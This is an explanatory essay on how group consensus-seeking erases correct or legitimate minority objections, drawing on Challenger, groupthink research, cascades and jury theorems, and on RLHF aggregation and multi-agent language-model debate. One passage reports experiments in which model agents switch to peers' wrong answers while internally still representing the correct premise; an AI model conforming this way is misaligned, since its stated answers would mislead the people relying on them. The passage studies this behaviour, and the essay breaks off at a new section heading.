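# When seeking consensus erases minority objections, in human groups and in language models

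## How an objection gets lost

Committees, juries and project teams often have to act on a single answer, and most try to agree on it first. Consensus-seeking is any procedure that rewards reaching or expressing agreement, such as a chair pressing for a unanimous recommendation or a mediator redrafting a text until everyone will sign it. Developers now build similar rewards into language models, the AI systems that produce text. Some of these models write statements meant to win a divided group's approval, and many more have behaviour shaped partly by the choices of paid raters. In any of these settings, someone can hold a minority objection, which is a view held by fewer members than the leading view, together with the reasons for it.

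Suppose that five people at a hospital assess a plan to move its patient records to a new computer system over a weekend. Four approve. Only the fifth, a pharmacist, has noticed that under the schedule the old system's allergy warnings stop on Friday night and the new system's do not start until Monday. The pharmacist's objection is correct, but it can still be lost at four points before it reaches anyone who could change the schedule.

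### Four points of loss

The pharmacist may never mention the objection. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 34 of them (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that they would be labelled negatively and that this would damage their relationships at work. About a third had kept quiet about problems with how the organisation ran, or ideas for running it better, which is roughly the pharmacist's situation. The interviewees came from part-time business classes and knew that the study was about speaking up, so the 85% figure is not an estimate for workplaces in general. The researchers also did not check whether the unspoken concerns were sound.

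The pharmacist might instead object, hear four colleagues explain why a weekend without warnings will not matter, and say "fine". The minutes then show five approvals, and a reader cannot tell whether the colleagues answered the objection or just wore the pharmacist down.

If the pharmacist holds firm, the group can vote, and the pharmacist loses four to one. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) explains that in a panel with an odd number of members, changing one ballot changes the result only when the two sides are one vote apart. At four to one, the pharmacist's ballot makes no difference to the outcome. The pharmacist's reasons still could, but the ballot doesn't record them.

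Finally, an objection can be lost in the memo that reports the decision, even after a good discussion. "The assessment group supports the plan" is a true description of a four-to-one vote, but the hospital director and anyone else who wasn't in the room can't tell from it that one member objected.

Three of these losses happened on one evening, 27 January 1986, before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening's events from testimony. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that the cold forecast for launch time, about 26 degrees Fahrenheit, would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. On a call with NASA managers, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53 degrees, the lowest O-ring temperature of any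 earlier launch. One NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and a senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position. He later testified that Thiokol usually had to show that the boosters were ready, but that evening it had slipped into trying to prove that they would not work, and had been unable to do so.

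The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Four of the company's managers then decided in favor of launching, and Boisjoly later told the Commission investigating the accident that nobody had polled him. The NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that the company had first recommended in writing against launching, or that its engineers still objected. The readiness paperwork was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problems. A booster joint failed the next morning, and all seven crew members died. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched had they known all the facts.

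Unlike the hospital's objection, this one began as a unanimous recommendation, as far as Boisjoly knew. It became a minority view only when the decision passed from the engineers to managers, so whether an objection belongs to a minority can depend on who counts as a member of the group. People also remember Challenger because it ended in disaster. Boisjoly admitted that evening that he could not quantify his concern, and five of the joints he worried about held. No commission investigates launches that go well despite an engineer's objection. Challenger is therefore useful for studying how an objection disappears, but it is poor evidence of how often lost objections were right.

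### Giving way and being persuaded

The reason someone withdraws an objection matters. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguished two reasons that earlier experimenters had lumped together as "group" influence. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations in order to win acceptance or avoid disapproval. Informational influence leads people to accept what others say "as evidence about reality". Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two usually occur together, but that either can occur without the other. People can say things they don't believe in order to fit in, and they can learn from an opponent they have no wish to please.

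Their experiment tried to separate the two. It used a task from the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a participant matches the length of a line after hearing others give the same wrong answer. The 101 students each faced 24 such trials. Those who sat face to face with three confederates of the experimenter copied the error 7.08 times on average. Those who sat behind partitions, pressed buttons and saw the others' supposed answers as lights copied it 5.92 times. Fifteen other students, also behind partitions, heard that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. They copied the error 12.47 times, about twice as often as the students behind partitions who were offered no prize, and seven of them wrote that they felt obligated to the rest of their group.

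Normative pressure should have been weak behind the partitions, yet the students still made far more errors than people who judge the lines alone, who make fewer than one each. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the remaining errors to informational influence. That is plausible, but they also conceded that many students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so some fear of disapproval probably remained. The simple step of having students first write their own judgement on a sheet of paper reduced errors more than the partitions did. Students who did this behind the partitions made 1.37 copied errors on average, compared with 5.92 for those who did not.

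The difference determines whether the hospital group can still recover the objection. A pharmacist who gave way to keep the peace still knows about the missing warnings and would report them in a secret ballot, but one whom the others persuaded no longer believes there is a problem, so the ballot would not reveal it. Giving way for informational reasons can be reasonable. If four competent colleagues each checked the schedule and saw no danger, their agreement is real evidence, though it is much weaker if three of them relied on the fourth.

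### Facts and values

Unlike many objections, the pharmacist's can be checked, because the warnings are either off from Friday to Monday or they are not. Correct dissent is a correct minority answer to a question with a known right answer. Suppose instead that the warnings stay on, but the move will close the walk-in clinic for the weekend. The fifth member thinks the savings do not justify turning away patients who cannot come on a weekday. The others disagree, and checking the schedule cannot settle the question. This is value dissent, a minority view on a question with no agreed right answer.

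Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives a philosophical account of why objections about facts and objections about values call for different treatment. A group can treat a person's judgement as evidence and weigh it by its content and by how well that person tracks the facts. Or it can treat the judgement as an exercise of authority, which counts because of who the person is, for instance a member of a representative sample of those the decision will affect. Coyne is writing about people who rate the outputs of language models, but the distinction applies to any group. Losing a correct objection about facts leaves the group with a worse answer. If the group loses an objection about values, its answer may still be reasonable, but it may have wronged someone who was entitled to a say, and no later discovery will show that the majority was mistaken.

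Findings about one kind of question therefore do not transfer to the other. If an experimenter with an answer key found that majorities are right nine times in ten, that would be a good reason to side with the majority about the warnings. It would be no reason to disregard a tenth of the town about the clinic, because the clinic question has no correct answer in that sense. Conversely, a text that gives every camp its proportional share of the wording may settle the clinic question fairly, but it would be useless on the warnings, since a sentence halfway between "on" and "off" is false. Coyne makes a similar distinction about counting judgements. Reducing the raters' answers to a single yes or no can be defensible when the question is one of objective fact. When the designers want to know a community's standards, they need the spread of opinion, which a single yes or no discards.

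Real decisions tend to mix questions of fact and value. Whether an O-ring seals at 26 degrees is a question of fact, but how much unproven danger is acceptable in a launch, and which side has to prove its case, are partly questions of value. Boisjoly himself granted that managers had a right to hear the engineers and then decide.

### How language models come into it

Three methods of using language models are relevant here, and the most widely used is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's choices. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but not helpful, so developers train it further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors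 wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then compared different outputs for the same request and marked which they preferred. The team used those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any output by predicting how much the contractors would like it. They then trained the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Such training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

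A rater's objection enters this process as a choice between outputs, without the reasons for it. InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so disagreement was common, but most comparisons went to a single contractor to save money. Such data cannot show which examples the others would have objected to. Ouyang and colleagues warned that where raters disagree, the average preference may be the wrong target. They gave the example of text that mainly affects a minority group, whose members' judgements might deserve more weight. The usual mathematics does not allow for this. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that it assumes one true reward function behind everyone's choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes disagreement under that assumption as noise around a fixed preference.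 That description fits a rater who has misread a factual answer, but not one who has different values.

Models also write group statements, which are meant for every member of a group to endorse. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that does this. Members write down their opinions, one model drafts many candidate statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule picks a winner, the members criticise it, and the system revises it. An objection can drop out of the statement during this process even though a member wrote it down.

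The remaining route involves only language models. Developers have several of them, called agents, discuss a question. Each agent answers alone, then sees the others' answers and arguments and may revise its own. The majority answer at the end wins. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that the clash of views may expose a mistake, but social pressure may also bury a correct minority opinion. Shu had seven model judges assess whether pieces of computer code were correct. On the 291 pieces for which the judges could be tracked throughout, they were unanimous 39.5% of the time before discussion and 95.2% after one round, while their accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Most of the rise in unanimity may not be due to conformity, because it was about four-fifths as large when Shu asked the judges to look again without showing them any other judge's view.

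In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested whether model agents that give in to their peers change their answer or only what they state. They asked questions such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. Answering requires identifying Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Agents that had first answered correctly switched to the peers' answer on 8% to 90% of questions, depending on which of four models was used. Ni and Zou decoded the models' internal activity at the moment of answering and checked whether the unmentioned country was among the 100 highest-ranked words. Among agents that had switched, it appeared there more often than an unrelated country did, by 85, 24 and 22 percentage points in three of the models and by a negligible 3 in the fourth. When Ni and Zou hid the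 agent's own earlier answer, the gap was between 25 and 43 points in all four.

So a model's written agreement can hide a premise that still supports a different answer. Comparing this with Boisjoly leaving the room defeated would be a stretch, because Ni and Zou caution that they read a premise and not a belief, and a model can work out "Spain" from the question alone while it writes "Rome".

### The question

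There are three main views on whether, and when, seeking agreement destroys objections that a group needed to keep. The first is that it silences people who are right. The second is that it mostly removes mistakes, so the group is usually better off without the objections it loses. The third is that neither claim holds in general, because what survives depends on the aggregation rule, the method that turns many people's judgements into one result. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) take the third view of group statements in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They argue that the voting rule inside the Habermas Machine can override a minority for the sake of a slight majority, and that a different rule would guarantee the minority the power to block.

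## The view that seeking agreement silences people who are right

John Stuart Mill gave this view its classic defence in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that silencing an opinion does harm whether the opinion is true or false. Everyone else loses the chance to correct a mistake if it is true, and the better understanding of their own position that comes from answering it if it is false. Mill thought it more common for each side to hold part of the truth, so that the majority needs the objection to supply what its own view lacks. He also argued that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false are treating themselves as infallible.

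Mill was worried about governments and intolerant publics. Modern proponents add that objections can disappear without anyone suppressing them. In *Conformity and Dissent*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) grants that copying other people is often sensible, because their actions carry information and because most of us want them to think well of us. But people who follow others do not disclose what they know. In *Why Societies Need Dissent*, Sunstein (2003) applied the argument to juries, panels of judges and other groups. He summarized the incentives in a line quoted by the whistleblowers' newsletter The Whistle (2004): "dissenters benefit others, while conformists benefit themselves". If that is right, groups will get less dissent than they need even when no member bullies the others.

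### How sensible people follow a mistake

The half of Sunstein's argument that concerns information comes from economics. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described an informational cascade, in which a person who has seen others' earlier choices does best to copy them, regardless of the person's own information.

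Suppose hospitals choose one after another between two record systems, A and B. At the start, either is equally likely to be the better one. Each hospital runs a private trial that favours the better system two times in three, so a trial favouring A doubles the odds that A is better, and a trial favouring B halves them. Later hospitals can see what earlier ones chose, but not their trial results.

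| Hospital | Own trial favours | Odds that A is better, all things considered | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 2 to 1 | A |
| Second | A | 4 to 1 | A |
| Third | B | 2 to 1 | A |
| Fourth | B | 2 to 1 | A |

The third hospital's own trial favors B, but it can infer from the two earlier choices that two trials favored A, so A is still the better bet. The fourth hospital knows that the third would have chosen A whatever its trial found, so it learns nothing from that choice. It faces the same calculation as the third, as does every later hospital.

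The first two trials both favor the worse system one time in nine and both favor the better system four times in nine. Otherwise they disagree. If a hospital follows its own trial when the evidence is evenly balanced, a disagreement leaves the next pair in the same position as the first. About one in five lines of hospitals eventually settles on the worse system. If 101 hospitals pooled their trial results and followed the majority, they would pick the better system more than 99.9% of the time. In a line that has settled on the worse system, about two-thirds of the later hospitals have evidence for the better one, but none of them acts on it.

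The cascade in this example is easy to break. If the third hospital chooses A but publishes its trial result, the public odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. A fourth hospital whose trial also favours B then has evenly balanced evidence and can follow its own trial. This is why economists regard cascades as fragile as well as inaccurate. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) found this pattern across the theoretical literature. The model applies less well to committees whose members explain their reasons, because they are already sharing the kind of evidence that the third hospital did not share. The danger is greatest when members take turns giving only their verdicts.

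Concern for reputation can also silence people, even those whose evidence is strong enough to break the cascade. Suppose the third hospital's director has a better trial, one that is right nine times in ten, and it favours B. The odds are now 9 to 4 that B is better. Suppose also that choosing the better system is worth 10 points to the director, and that being the only one to choose B means losing 5 points of goodwill. Choosing B instead of A raises the expected benefit from 3.1 points to 6.9, but this gain of 3.8 is less than the 5 points lost, so the director chooses A. The next director sees three hospitals in agreement and would look even more isolated by choosing B. Sunstein and others call this a reputational cascade.

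The two reasons correspond to Deutsch and Gerard's informational and normative influence. The earlier choices persuade the third hospital in the table, which is informational influence, while the director with the strong trial gives way without being persuaded, which is normative influence.

Fear for one's reputation can silence a majority too. Ramon Aldag's *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?* (2022) traces the idea of pluralistic ignorance to work that Richard Schanck published in 1932. Each member who disagrees with the preferred solution believes that nobody else does, and so keeps quiet. If three of the five people assessing the hospital's weekend move have doubts, each may hear no objection, conclude that the other four are satisfied, and approve. The vote is then five to none for a plan that most of the group privately doubts.

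### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis offered a more ambitious account of why close-knit groups go wrong. In *Groupthink* (1971), he asked how President Kennedy's very able advisers could have approved the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba by a small brigade of exiles. He concluded that the search for agreement in a cohesive group can become strong enough to override realistic appraisal of the alternatives. He developed the theory further in books published in 1972 and 1982.

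Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out Janis's full theory of groupthink as a causal chain. It starts with cohesion, which Janis thought necessary but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes likely when the group's structure also has faults, such as isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite option, no methodical procedure, or members who share a background and outlook. Stress makes it even more likely, especially when members see little hope of improving on the leader's plan or have lost confidence after recent failures.

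Under these conditions members seek agreement, and eight symptoms follow. They feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They also put pressure on doubters, censor themselves and mistake silence for consent, while some become "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information. As a result, the group considers few options, does not re-examine the one it prefers, searches poorly for information and makes no contingency plans, so it will probably fail.

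Janis found most of this in the Bay of Pigs meetings. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian advising President Kennedy, sent him and Secretary of State Dean Rusk a memorandum with strong objections, but raised only "a few timid questions" in the meetings. At a birthday party, the President's brother Robert told Schlesinger that the decision was made and that he should not push any further. At the most important meeting, the President asked members for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger. Rusk never told the group that three officials outside it also objected. The President asked many sceptical questions himself, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt at once instead of asking who shared it. None of the advisers challenged the CIA's wrong assumptions that Castro's air force was ineffectual and his army weak.

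Schlesinger knew what he thought and later reproached himself for not saying it. That does not quite fit the theory built around him, because Janis thought that members of a close group mostly suppress their doubts without noticing, having absorbed its norms and wanting to believe in its plans. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a re-analysis by Clark McCauley that found outward compliance like Schlesinger's in two of six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam.

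### How the theory fared in tests

Janis built his theory of groupthink mainly from disasters. Aldag and Fuller objected that studying disasters alone cannot establish what causes them, since successful groups may have had the same features. Janis also examined two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy handled the missile crisis with largely the same advisers as the Bay of Pigs invasion, after changing how they worked. But all eight decisions that McCauley re-analysed, good and bad, came from cohesive groups under external threat, so neither cohesion nor threat can explain why some went wrong.

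The later steps in the causal chain have better support. Esser reports a study of 19 international crises by Herek, Janis and Huth, in which decisions with more procedural defects had worse results for American interests. The study is useful evidence that sloppy deliberation does harm, although people who know that a decision failed tend to infer that the process behind it was bad. It doesn't show that cohesion caused the sloppiness.

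Experimenters have tried to produce groupthink by creating its supposed causes. Matie Flowers (1977) asked student teams to resolve a school crisis. Some teams were friends and others were strangers, and Flowers trained each team's leader either to invite discussion or to press for a particular decision. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, while friendship made no difference. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the reverse of what Janis predicted. Esser also cites a pooled analysis of nine laboratory studies that found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions.

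Aldag and Fuller concluded that the full theory had little support. No study had tested all of it, and none had produced results fully consistent with it. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, and few of the experiments had found that groupthink conditions led to worse decisions. In 2000, Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in a single experiment. Aldag reports that two results came out as predicted and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. *Groupthink among health professional teams in patient care* (2022) also found few empirical studies, and disagreement about what the term means in clinical practice.

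Defenders reply that most of these experiments did not create the conditions Janis had in mind. Students who happen to be friends, working on an invented problem, have little at stake and may not think of themselves as a group. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues tried to create those conditions in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992). They had some groups discuss what their members had in common and wear group labels. They also warned some groups that training classes would watch a video of them if they performed badly. Groups with both the shared identity and the threat made poor decisions. In a further experiment, groups under the same conditions made better decisions if they could blame a distraction for possible failure, which suggests that members had been protecting the group's image. This is the best experimental evidence for the theory, but it is not clear-cut, because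 groups with neither the identity nor the threat also did badly.

Defenders also reply, as Esser does, that groupthink is a syndrome, which an observer can recognise without finding every symptom. A group with no enemy, for example, has nobody to stereotype. That is reasonable, but Janis wrote in 1989 that practically all the symptoms had to be present, along with the conditions and the defects. If a few symptoms are enough, almost any bad decision will qualify, since confidence and pressure to agree are common even in groups that decide well.

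The part of groupthink that research supports is narrower than the popular idea, and more useful. Leaders who push their own solution usually get less information and fewer options from the group, a result that Esser found in several experiments using different methods. Aldag and Fuller point out that this is close to true by definition, since a leader who discourages alternatives will hear fewer of them. Still, a leader's behavior is something a group can change. Esser also mentions an experiment by Kameda and Sugimori (1993), who were not testing groupthink, in which groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. That result bears more directly on consensus-seeking than any finding about cohesion does.

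### What a persistent dissenter can do

The psychologist Serge Moscovici thought other psychologists had paid too much attention to how people conform. In *Influence of a Consistent Minority* (1969), Moscovici and colleagues reversed the proportions of Asch's line experiment, placing two confederates among four real participants. Each group judged the colour of 36 slides, all blue but in different shades. In one condition the confederates called every slide green. In another they called 24 slides green and 12 blue.

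With the consistent pair, 8.42% of the participants' answers were "green", against 1.25% with the inconsistent pair. A colour discrimination test indicated that the change went beyond what participants said, and Moscovici concluded that a minority gets its view adopted by being consistent. This suggests that someone like the hospital's pharmacist has a better chance of persuading others by repeating an objection firmly than by softening it to seem reasonable. But even with the consistent pair, more than nine in ten answers were not "green". The slides were also blue, so the minority was wrong and led the people it influenced into error.

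Charlan Nemeth, who worked with Moscovici, thought a minority could be useful even when it was wrong. In a 1986 paper, *Differential Contributions of Majority and Minority Influence*, Nemeth argued that majorities and minorities change how people think as well as what they conclude. People who disagree with a majority tend to feel some stress and assume that it may be right. They focus on the problem from the majority's point of view, which Nemeth called convergent thinking. People who face a persistent minority first assume that it is wrong, but its refusal to give way makes them wonder why. They then look at more sides of the problem and may find an answer that neither camp had proposed. Nemeth called this divergent thinking and held that it leads, on balance, to better decisions.

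The boldest claim that holders of this view make is that even false objections can help a group, because it gives groups a reason to hear objections before knowing which are correct. Mill thought that false objections help people understand why they are right, while Nemeth thought that they help people discover something new. *Differential processing and attitude change following majority versus minority arguments* (1996) describes an experiment on a more cautious hypothesis, that minorities sometimes prompt divergent thinking, which might then change people's attitudes on related issues. Aldag and Fuller also cite Nemeth's 1986 argument that moving towards the majority's view is desirable when the majority is correct.

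## The view that agreement mostly removes mistakes

If majorities are usually correct, most objections that disappear as a group reaches agreement are mistaken, and a member who gives way to the others is usually reasoning soundly. The mathematical case for this view goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who proved the first jury theorem in 1785.

### What a vote count implies

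Condorcet's theorem is about a group that chooses between two options, such as guilty and innocent, by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists two assumptions about the voters. They are competent, meaning that each is more likely than not to be right, and independent, meaning that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. If both assumptions hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

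Suppose the five people assessing the hospital's weekend move face a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. All five are right 16.8% of the time (0.7⁵), exactly four 36.0% (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3), and exactly three 30.9% (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²). The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, much more often than any one member.

The same arithmetic shows how often the minority is right. A 3 to 2 split occurs when three members are right (30.9% of the time) or when only two are (13.2%). So the two who lose the vote are right in 30% of such splits. A lone dissenter against four is right about 7% of the time.

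A lone dissenter who knows only that all five are equally reliable should therefore switch. Holding out against four such colleagues would be justified only if the dissenter were right about 97% of the time on questions of this kind. The pharmacist may well be that reliable about allergy warnings, but probably not about the cost of software licences.

This reasoning also suggests that the people who copied wrong answers in Asch's line task were less foolish than they seem. People who judge the lines alone make fewer than one error in 24 trials, so if three of them independently contradict a fourth, the odds are more than 500 to 1 that the three are right. Even face to face, Deutsch and Gerard's students usually trusted their own eyes, which this calculation does not justify. Those who copied went wrong because the confederates' answers were not independent. However, the calculation assumes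 that every line is equally hard to judge, and a student could reasonably have been surer about an easy one.

The argument covers only dissent that is correct, because jury theorems assume that one of the two options is objectively correct, as Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury Theorems*.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Independence is the weaker of Condorcet's two assumptions. Suppose one question in five is misleading, perhaps because all five members have read the same faulty data sheet. Each member is right only 10% of the time on those questions and 85% on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 78% of the time. The table compares how often the majority is wrong in the two cases.

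| Vote | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if one question in five misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 23% |
| 4 to 1 | 7% | 18% |
| 5 to 0 | 1% | 25% |

A lone dissenter is now right more than twice as often as before. Unanimity is the most reassuring result when errors are independent, but it is now the least reliable of the three results, because a misleading question usually misleads everyone.

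Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that competence and independence are fundamentally in tension. In this example, the members are competent on average across all the questions, but their errors are not independent because they tend to fail on the same ones. On the misleading questions alone, their errors are independent, but they are no longer competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the claim that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises, but they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. The example fits both conclusions, since accuracy rises from 70% for one member to 78% for five and 80% for 101, but no group of any size could exceed 80%.

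Experimenters can produce shared errors of this kind by asking questions that suggest a single compelling but wrong answer. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory tests of a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer, learn what others answered and may then revise. The groups easily went wrong on such questions, even when logic alone was enough to find the right answer. Participants who admitted at the start that they were unsure learned more than those who started out confident in a wrong answer.

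### When the truth can be shown

Defenders of agreement have good evidence that a correct minority can persuade the others by giving reasons, which a vote count leaves out. Much of this evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many pick A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could.

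David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave this task to students. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, report that 10% to 20% of people solved it alone, but 70% to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found a smaller but still large gain, from 9% to 50%.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called this pattern "truth wins", meaning that one member who has understood the problem is enough to persuade the whole group. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) expected it on what they called intellective tasks, where someone can demonstrate the right answer by logic, mathematics or the meaning of words. One of their conditions was that the member who is right has enough ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the answer to the others.

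Trouche and colleagues used a different puzzle to test whether argument was what persuaded people. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it is impossible to tell. Swiss students answered alone and then in groups of three to five that had to reach a consensus. Of the 87 students in the analysis, 22% were right before discussion and 63% afterwards. If groups of five such students had voted on their first answers, a majority would have been right only about 7% of the time.

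In all 11 groups where at least one member began with the right answer, the group adopted it. In five of them, a single member persuaded colleagues who all agreed on a wrong answer. The researchers left out one other group, whose members followed the logic but objected that "married" and "not married" do not cover some people, such as widowers.

These students did more than defer to someone confident. In four of the 11 groups, the member or members who were right were not the most confident. Many students also understood the argument, since 39% later solved two new versions of the puzzle alone, including one whose answer really was "cannot be determined". In a separate online experiment, participants read one written argument against their own answer. Of the 166 who were wrong, 39% switched to the right answer, while none of the 19 who were right switched to the wrong one.

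The pharmacist could demonstrate the gap in the warnings in the same way. But groups do not always agree on the right answer, even when it can be proved. When Trouche and colleagues gave three arithmetic problems to ten-year-olds, the right answer prevailed in 14 of 15 eligible groups on two of the problems but in only eight of 13 on the third, where confident children often persuaded their group to accept a wrong answer. They also cite a 2013 study by Aramovich and Larson, in which people who alone had the right answer tended not to mention it if they lacked confidence, in which case discussion cannot help. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso found that Argentinian students judged logical arguments better in groups overall, but were no better at judging the invalid ones.

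Members also need to exchange reasons. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier gave large groups a problem with a counterintuitive answer. The right answer spread when participants could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to help most when members disagree but share an incentive to do well. The groups in the truth-wins experiments had to reach a consensus, but they did well because someone first argued against the leading answer, so the experiments are weak evidence for hurrying a group towards agreement.

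### When nobody can prove the answer

Many questions, such as how many patients the clinic will see next year, have a right answer that no group member can prove. The average of many people's guesses can still be surprisingly accurate because high and low guesses partly cancel out. This effect is known as the wisdom of crowds. The usual advice is to keep the guesses independent, and a well-known experiment seems to support it.

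Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for close estimates. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's estimates on others, and no information about the group's answers on the rest. Seeing other people's estimates greatly narrowed the spread and made the students more confident, but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. The true value also tended to fall nearer the edge of the range of estimates than the middle, so the group's estimates would have been a worse guide for someone relying on them for advice.

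The narrowing is less damaging than it sounds, because three quantities are tied together:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

Suppose the true figure is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150. Their average is 110. If each then moves halfway towards that average, the guesses become 95, 105 and 130. The average is still 110, but the guesses are less spread out and closer to the truth on the whole, with the average squared error falling from 967 to 317. The same must have happened in Zurich if the spread fell while the group's error stayed about the same, and *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) cites a reanalysis by Farrell (2011) that confirmed it. In the example, though, the one person who started with the right figure has moved from 100 to 105, becoming less accurate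 even as the members improved on average.

Becker also describes a larger experiment, written up with Devon Brackbill, in which the group's average did improve. It placed 1,040 people in online networks of 40, where they made an estimate, saw the average of their neighbours' estimates and revised twice. When everyone had the same number of neighbours, the spread fell by 43% and the error of the group's average by 10%. The average did not improve significantly among people who revised without seeing anyone else's estimate. Becker attributes the improvement to people who started close to the truth, because they changed their estimates less and so pulled the others towards them. In other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else, and the group's estimates moved towards that person's. The error fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the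 group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the size found in the equal networks.

Participants in both experiments exchanged only numbers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), people could talk. At a public event, 5,180 people wrote down answers to questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then formed groups of five that had one minute to agree on an answer. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first guesses. On questions that the groups had not discussed, second guesses reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so thinking again does not explain the gain. In a laboratory repeat with 100 people, participants said that sharing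 arguments had contributed more to their consensus than averaging or following the most confident member.

However, a single group's consensus was no better than the average of five independent guesses. The benefit appeared only when the researchers combined the answers of several groups. Discussion made the answers within each group more alike but pushed the groups further apart, and their remaining errors partly cancelled out. This supports combining the answers of small groups that each reach agreement separately, but it does not show that one committee should trust its own consensus.

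In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the best arrangement of influence depends on the group's first estimates. This contradicts the idea, which Becker's networks might suggest, that equal influence is always best. When most guesses are low and a few are enormous, those few distort a simple average, and giving some members more influence tends to reduce the error. When the guesses are spread more evenly, equal influence works better. A group can tell which case applies without knowing the right answer if its members write down their first estimates before anyone speaks.

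## The view that the counting rule decides what survives

A chair who reports that a committee "reached consensus" may have averaged its members' scores, counted their votes or looked for a text that nobody rejected. These methods can produce different statements from the same opinions. Social choice theorists, who study mathematically how individual opinions become collective decisions, therefore think that whether a minority's view survives depends on the rule used to combine opinions and on whether the result has to be a single answer. They doubt that agreement in itself either silences people or corrects them. Many researchers on pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reflect several points of view instead of one, share this position.

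### One set of scores, several winners

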